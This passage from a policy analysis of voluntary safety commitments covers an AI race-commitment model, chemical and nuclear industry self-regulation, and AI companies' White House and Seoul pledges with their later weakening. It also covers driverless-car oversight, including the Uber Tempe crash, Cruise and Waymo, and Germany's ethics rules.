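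Han and colleagues then let each pair agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a developer that refuses can go fast without punishment. If a developer accepts and then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some of its own speed.

They compared this with a blanket rule that punishes all unsafe work. When punishers lost little and their targets lost a lot, the blanket rule stopped developers from going fast even at low risk, where going fast would have earned them more. When punishers lost a lot, much unsafe work survived in the middle range. Commitments did better in both situations. At low risk, honest risk-takers declined to sign and went fast. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, be careful with other signatories, punish cheats,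 and go fast against anyone who refused to sign, so refusing brought no advantage.

Han and colleagues, citing Collingridge's dilemma, argue that nobody has the data early enough to say which range of risk applies. A regulator that did know could punish unsafe work only in the middle range.

The model supports less than the paper's title suggests, because only the signing is voluntary. Once both developers have signed, the agreement binds them, and Han and colleagues propose legal contracts to enforce it. Their work is therefore a better argument for contracts than for the unenforced pledges AI companies usually make. The punishment is also severe. In the main runs, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. It is hard to think what one company could lawfully do to another to slow it that much, though Han and colleagues suggest damaging its public reputation.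 The model also has no term for the chance of detection. In effect, *d* is 1 and cheating is always detected, which removes the hardest part of the two-firm example.

In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and "society" consists of the developers. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as low risk and speed can be the best outcome for society. If accidents also hurt the public, speed would be best in a narrower range of cases, and the case against blanket regulation would be much weaker.

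Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave similarly, and leave commitments among many developers to later work. But a developer in their model can be careful with one partner and fast with the next. A company training a single large model has to choose one pace for all its rivals, so one rival outside the agreement can put the agreement at risk.

### Chemicals: a promise without a penalty

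In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the American industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. As King and Lenox point out, a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another for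 breaking a collective agreement.

King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that federal law requires. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that were dirty for their sector were more likely to join the programme, as were large and well-known ones. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They found no evidence that it helped members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could show real progress while still lagging behind non-members.

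The main doubt about this result is that firms with hard-to-clean plants may have joined to get help, in which case their slow progress would not show that the programme failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they predicted the firm's membership partly from the characteristics of its other plants. Local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant, for instance, may make the company more likely to join, but it doesn't directly clean up its Louisiana plant. The method assumes that cleaner technology does not spread between a firm's plants, which they checked statistically but could not observe.

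They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of ordinary progress. One possible explanation, suggested earlier by King and Lenox, is that membership makes firms look alike from outside and offers some protection after an accident, so a firm that feels safer from its critics may make less effort.

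The association later tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme. If so, the useful pressure came from outsiders with access to public data.

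### Other environmental programmes

Other programmes have done better than Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary pollution schemes quite effective, while others find them useless or worse.

Most of the studies covered a single programme, so they could not show how much its design mattered. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that participants' environmental results depended on the quality of a programme's governance, meaning the rigour of its internal rules and mechanisms. It also found that well-governed programmes improved participants' financial results, which would give firms a selfish reason to join.

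Independent verification may matter most. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, includes it. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American manufacturing sites, found that the standard attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, and that they improved further after adopting it. By contrast, the dirtier firms had joined Responsible Care. Outside checks seem to discourage firms that only want protection from criticism, although firms willing to pay for an audit may also be more serious to begin with.

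Coglianese and Nash (2016) reviewed the research in *Motivating Without Mandates* and are less hopeful. When studies detect any effect from voluntary programmes, it is usually small, and the most effective programmes are backed by community pressure and the threat of regulation. They conclude that voluntary programmes can at best modestly supplement regulation.

### Nuclear power: the main favourable case

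After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the industry's safety changed afterwards and treats INPO as a surprising success. His title comes from a utility chief's remark that each licence holder was hostage to all the others. Utilities can make electricity in other ways, so a second accident anywhere might have closed every nuclear plant in the country.

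*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on Rees to describe how INPO works. By 2010, INPO's teams had done more than 1,200 plant reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president shows the chief executives how each company ranks, from one down to five. The best companies receive plaques, and the problems of the worst are discussed frankly. One executive called it "management by embarrassment". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates among the ways it holds companies to account.

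INPO gives each plant's report only to the plant's owner. It used to circulate the reports across the industry, but inspectors softened their wording because the executives feared the consequences. According to Ellis, discussions became more candid once the reports were confidential. Wider publicity can therefore weaken an inspection, even though King and Lenox want outsiders to know more. INPO partly solved the problem by showing competitors the grade but not the details.

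When embarrassment failed to fix problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO put pressure on the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Inspectors had found that managers were not enforcing standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met the company's leaders, but the next inspection still went badly. INPO then formed an industry panel, which harshly criticised senior management. The company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

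INPO cannot close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In terms of the race, INPO made detection likely and the commission could impose a very large penalty.

The industry's record did improve. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, unplanned outages became rarer, and no major accident followed Three Mile Island. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the operators were subject to it, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were for chemicals. Taylor and Wolak list other changes over the same years. The commission revised its oversight,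 specialist companies took over more of the plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered the INPO model for oil drilling. It saw self-policing as "an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. One complication in copying the model, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, was that INPO, unlike the oil industry, had only 26 utilities at 66 sites to deal with. The commission also thought that oil companies might need an antitrust exemption before they could inspect one another, Scientific American's *Safety First* reports.

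### Which of these conditions AI shares

King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. AI has few such people so far. King and Lenox studied chemical companies, which had to report their emissions by law, and they say a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody publishes a comparable count of the safety tests that AI developers have skipped. Researchers have scored AI companies on their pledges, but they relied largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

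A regulator backs some AI promises, such as the European code of practice for general-purpose models. A pledge that companies make only to one another lacks this backing, and antitrust law may limit what they can do to a member that breaks it.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few firms, which makes it easier to watch them all and to notice who is missing. Care robots and other AI products are closer to chemicals, with many makers, most of which get little public attention. But even an agreement among a few frontier firms has to include every firm that matters. American utilities did not have to worry about losing customers to foreign reactors, whereas a frontier developer in a country outside the agreement could act like the third firm in the race.

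It is harder to judge whether shared danger will make AI companies police one another. Their leaders have reason to fear a disaster at any one company, since it could well lead to strict rules for all of them. But Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lacked the nuclear industry's incentive to police one another, because people regard finance as essential and governments will not shut it down. AI companies might have that incentive now and lose it as more of the economy comes to depend on them.

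The clearest difference is how much a firm can gain by cheating. For most of INPO's early history, regulators set the price of electricity, so a utility could gain little extra profit by cutting corners. Taylor and Wolak worried that newer wholesale markets were changing this. Prices there could reach $3,000 a megawatt-hour, against running costs of about $15, which might tempt an owner to keep an unsafe reactor running through a shortage. Frontier developers compete for customers, investors and staff, and may expect a large advantage from releasing a model first. In the two-firm race, a firm gained only 1 by cheating. If it gained 3, a penalty of 2 would not deter it even if every breach were detected.

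## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

If detection matters as much as the two-firm race suggests, AI companies will probably keep the promises that outsiders can easily check and neglect those that are burdensome and hard to check. They have made enough public promises since 2023 for researchers to test this prediction.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, the White House secured a first round of eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' limits. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came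 into force.

The wording of the White House commitments had gaps from the start. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of their scope. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply when a company released a slightly weaker model. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best.

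At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute access for this testing.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second round of commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six were Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China. Nvidia and other companies joined later.

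*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is firmer than the White House text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies could change their approaches, provided they told the public what had changed and why.

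The newest round of commitments is much vaguer. On 4 December 2026, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs published the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland that September. They state that AI must serve people and the environment and should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

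It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants in the drafting. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls several of them signatories, citing the BBC, but Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. The charity offers the principles as values for judging hard choices, and they give outsiders little to check, unlike the joint commitment that developers made with the White House in September 2026, which now has deadlines.

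### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House created no mechanism to monitor its commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to monitor them from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and applied them to all 16 companies. For example, to earn the point for "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to identify such a team in its documents and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

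Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues found that AI developers scored about 52% on average for keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

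| Commitment | What it asked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Marking AI-made audio and images, and tools to detect them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publishing models' abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests | 64% |
| Societal risk research | Support for safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Information sharing | Telling other companies and governments about dangers | 53% |
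| Red-teaming | Having insiders and outsiders try to draw harmful behaviour from models | 35% |
| Society's challenges | Support for useful research, training and public understanding | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Guarding the files that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The paper contains two figures for weight security. The figure is 17% if Palantir is one of eleven companies that scored zero, as stated in the text, and 23% if Palantir received full marks, as shown in the detailed results. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment either way, which is worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

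The 92% score for provenance overstates how well the industry did. Many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

All 16 companies published what their models could do, which is also how they sell them. Only five received the point for reporting safety evaluations, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. This is roughly what one would expect if companies mostly do what is profitable, but the scores depend too heavily on what companies choose to publish to show whether that is true.

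### Silence and conduct

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done the work without disclosing it, and in security it may have had good reason, since details of its defenses can help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they add that for each security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

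Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised disclosure, so it is the only one a company breaks just by staying silent. The researchers score silence as failure on the other seven as well, because the companies made their commitments publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. This scoring is a fair test of whether a company has given the public grounds to believe it, but a poor test of whether the company kept its word.

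The 64% for public reporting is therefore the best evidence of actual breaches. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points in that category because it did not report its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

The method can also be too generous, since a published policy earns the point whether or not anyone follows it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but the researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there.

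Companies' own accounts of their compliance are little help in judging whether they kept their commitments. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, as fulfilling one commitment, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

### Grading the safety frameworks

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it called for a document by a set date. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found frameworks from 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They listed six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung appear in neither list.

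According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of the six companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in mid-2026. Outsiders can identify this as a broken promise without access to confidential company information.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

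Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by those of OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median score was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. A company with the median score could triple it to 54% by adopting the best existing answer to each criterion.

The companies did best at explaining how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, where 10 of the 12 scored at least 50%. None scored even 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most relied on words like "severe" without defining them. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

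These percentages compare companies' frameworks with an ideal that other industries took decades to approach, so low scores partly reflect how new the AI industry is. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers graded companies' written commitments, which companies don't always follow. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

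For a July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade them from A to F. Not every expert graded every subject. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

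The B− and the 34% are not on comparable scales, since the experts chose their own weights. The two gradings are also not fully independent, because the institute took its indicators for this subject from SaferAI. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but Anthropic replaced its policy between the two gradings, so they assessed different policies.

### How the promise to pause weakened

SaferAI had scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 appeared in February 2026. A Future of Life Institute reviewer described the change as a retreat from a commitment to pause unilaterally to mere "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do, and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

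Other developers made similar changes. According to one reviewer, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows requirements to be adjusted depending on what competitors do. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. All four companies had also dropped their bans on military uses of their models.

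In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The promise made no exception for what competitors might do. A company that proceeds with a model above its threshold because a competitor did so has broken that promise, unless the clause allowing approaches to "evolve" is broad enough to cover this.

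Some of the companies cite competition to justify the change, and the race with an outsider showed that this argument has force. Holding back a model also prevents less harm if a rival already sells one with the same dangerous ability. A company might reasonably say that it will stop if the others do.

When a pledge depends on what rivals do, that condition has to be as precise as the promise. Suppose three developers each reserve the right to match the least careful of the others. If one drops a safety test and the other two follow, standards fall at all three without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively in this way. A useful conditional pledge would at least specify which rivals count, what evidence of their conduct is enough, and who decides.

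Developers can also drop thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability, and xAI left them out of the final framework it released in August. The timing raises the possibility that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but doesn't prove it.

The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes to their commitments, but Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments seemed to have weakened "without clear justification". If a company keeps no log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or lowering its standards.

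Some revisions weakened companies' frameworks, but others added to them. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models that it uses only internally. Meta described its risks in more detail, and Anthropic's framework provides for third-party audits. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

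Those laws may also have encouraged some of the softening, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Competition and the fear of fines both encourage softer wording, so their effects are hard to separate.

The effect of even a firm promise depends on who can invoke it. At OpenAI, company leaders can override the internal safety advisory group, and the institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. In both cases, the people under the most commercial pressure seem to make the final decision.

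The White House signatories had presented their commitments as a stopgap until regulation arrived. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Did the pledges change what companies do?

The number of frameworks is the best evidence that the pledges raised minimum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before Seoul, but most of the other companies wrote one only after the summit had set a deadline. Some of the later frameworks contain specific commitments. Naver, which scored only 10% overall, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, while most of the 12 companies commit to no regular schedule. Even a middling framework also gives critics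 and regulators something to hold a company to, which they did not have before.

The White House scores are consistent with a less flattering explanation, that companies committed to what they already did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, so the first group's two extra months explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices matched the commitments better.

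There is a similar split between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and other companies. The six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum began in the same month as the first White House commitments and publishes guidance to help companies meet such pledges, so it may have helped its members keep theirs. But the companies that already spend the most on safety are probably the ones that join, so a simple comparison of members with non-members is misleading.

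This scoring gives a company that had tested its models for years the same point as one that started the week after the announcement. To tell whether the commitments changed what companies did, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed. Nobody has yearly records on AI companies comparable to the records King and Lenox used for chemical plants. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

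Of the four companies in the institute's index that had no safety framework, Z.ai and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− for safety frameworks, and Mistral and DeepSeek got an F, so signing made no visible difference to their grades. The comparison is crude, and four companies are far too few to prove anything, especially as three of them work under Chinese regulation.

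The pledges probably led more companies to write things down. There is much less evidence that they led any company to make a serious sacrifice, and the promise to pause could have required the largest one. Companies risked little by making that promise in 2024, when weaker models made a pause unlikely. By mid-2026, developers had built models they judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and four of the leading companies had loosened the promise.

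## Tests on physical machines: vehicles, robots and weapons

A developer can skip a safety test on a language model without anyone outside noticing, but a driverless car that hits someone leaves physical evidence and usually a police report. If firms keep promises mainly when others can detect violations, soft law should work better for physical machines. The type of customer also matters, and the customer for weapons is usually a state.

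### Driverless cars and the voluntary self-assessment

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards in the United States, began with soft law for driverless cars. In 2017, its *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* invited developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment explaining how they dealt with 12 safety elements. These include the conditions in which the car can drive, how it detects objects, what it does when something fails, and how the company tests it. The 2016 version of the guidance had also asked about ethical considerations, but the agency dropped that element.

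The self-assessments were meant to show the public that companies were considering safety, working with the Department of Transportation, encouraging industry norms and building public trust. They were not meant to determine whether the cars were safe. NHTSA set no format and did not require companies to send it a copy.

Few companies took part at first. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, counted three self-assessments when 55 companies had permits to test in California. He compared the assessments to "slick marketing brochures". By early 2019, NHTSA could name 12 companies that had published one. About a year later, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*, 23 of California's 66 permit holders had done so. NHTSA's current index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies, including Apple, which abandoned its car project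 in 2024.

Some of the missing companies probably had little to report, since a permit holder may run only one or two test cars. The content of the self-assessments is a bigger problem than the number published. Ensar Becic of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, told FreightWaves that some were detailed and technical while others were marketing. The guidance contained no measures for judging whether a company had met its safety goals. In comments that NHTSA later summarised, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that companies did not have to describe any plan for sharing data that could be used to check their claims. A company could therefore cover all 12 elements without showing readers whether its cars were safer than a competitor's.

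### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own software, with an operator behind the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off when their software was driving. The operator, whom they had left as the last safeguard, was looking at her phone.

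The NTSB blamed the fatal crash on the operator's inattention, but traced Uber's poor supervision of its operators to an "inadequate safety culture", according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. Arizona's voluntary regime had attracted Uber, which moved its test cars there in December 2016. California had revoked the cars' registrations because the company refused to apply for the permit it required.

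Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, eight months after the crash. An earlier one might have made no difference, because nobody was responsible for reviewing it and asking about pedestrians who cross mid-block. The board therefore recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including its monitoring of the person at the wheel. The evaluation matters more, because companies can submit marketing material even if filing is mandatory.

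NHTSA replied that it would review the recommendations carefully, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). It has kept the scheme voluntary, and the current federal paperwork approval runs until April 2028.

### Crash reports that companies must file

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report crashes (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*). It needed no new statute because Congress had already given it the power to demand information about possible defects. The order is a counterexample to the claim that hard law always arrives too late.

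NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current crash-reporting requirements. A company must report a crash involving its driverless car within five days if the crash kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an air bag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report most lesser crashes monthly. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it hears an allegation from any source, including the press, so it cannot delay reporting by declining to verify the facts.

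In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Companies face no comparable routine penalty for leaving something out of their voluntary self-assessments.

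Mandatory reporting has its own gaps. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed its reporting order, for example by excusing companies from reporting many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the changes did little about underreporting. Crash counts are also hard to interpret without data on how far the cars drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), for example, counts 927 reported crashes in the preceding 12 months and two deaths since 2021.

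### California and the freeway restriction on Waymo

California has required permits for driverless testing since 2018, but its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could penalize companies only by suspending or revoking their permits. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV thought a full suspension too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October, the DMV withdrew the company's driverless permits over claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

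The voluntary cut was a reasonable stopgap, but it worked only because the DMV could have shut Cruise down. It also became the model for a binding rule. In April 2026, the state gave the department power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed and the weather its cars can drive in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles at each stage before moving to the next, and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Police can issue notices for moving violations. Companies must also report when their cars get stuck in traffic. The California State Assembly notes that the department had previously learned about these incidents from social media and the news.

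The DMV used its new power on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Under the old rules, the department could only have taken every Waymo car off the road or asked the company to make changes voluntarily.

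The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It then issued two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The pause outside California was voluntary, but the legal risk of continuing made it an easy choice. If a Waymo car had hit a road worker in Phoenix a week later, the company would have struggled to explain to a jury why it was still offering freeway rides there.

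Binding rules didn't prevent the incidents. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the restrictions and corrective actions that followed did not keep it from happening again. Regulators were still reacting to failures, but this time they could act before anyone died.

Federal rules on how driverless cars must behave were still in preparation. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that NHTSA planned objective tests of driving ability and hoped to finish them before the end of President Trump's term. The agency was also proposing to remove requirements written for human drivers, such as a brake pedal. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House panel advanced in February, would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New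 Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), and so could weaken the powers California has just used. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to the draft because companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases to NHTSA. Safety cases kept in company files would have the same main weakness as the self-assessment.

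### Germany's ethics commission

Germany started with the ethical question that NHTSA had dropped. In 2016 its transport ministry appointed a commission of 14 experts under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, several of them about unavoidable crashes.

The commission held that software must put human life ahead of animals and property. The software must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset one victim against another, although programming a car to reduce the total number of injuries may be justifiable. People who create the risk by travelling must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission also held that nobody can write a standard in advance for a true dilemma between one life and another.

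These rules began as soft law, but parts of them became binding four years later. Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows cars without drivers in approved areas. It requires their accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority, and forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable. The commission could influence the statute because the government had asked for its advice and intended to legislate. The commission had also written prohibitions that a lawyer could turn into statute, whereas NHTSA had asked companies to describe themselves.

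The prohibition on sorting victims by age probably didn't constrain carmakers, since none had asked to do it. The rule protecting uninvolved people is more demanding because buyers may want a car that puts its occupants first. In 2016 a car magazine quoted a Mercedes-Benz manager as saying that the company's cars would save the people inside. The company replied that he had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives. The 2021 statute doesn't explicitly include the rule protecting uninvolved people or settle whether a car may swerve towards one person to spare five. Such crashes are rare, so the legislation is better evidence of how advice becomes law than of any effect on deaths.

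### A pledge not to arm robots

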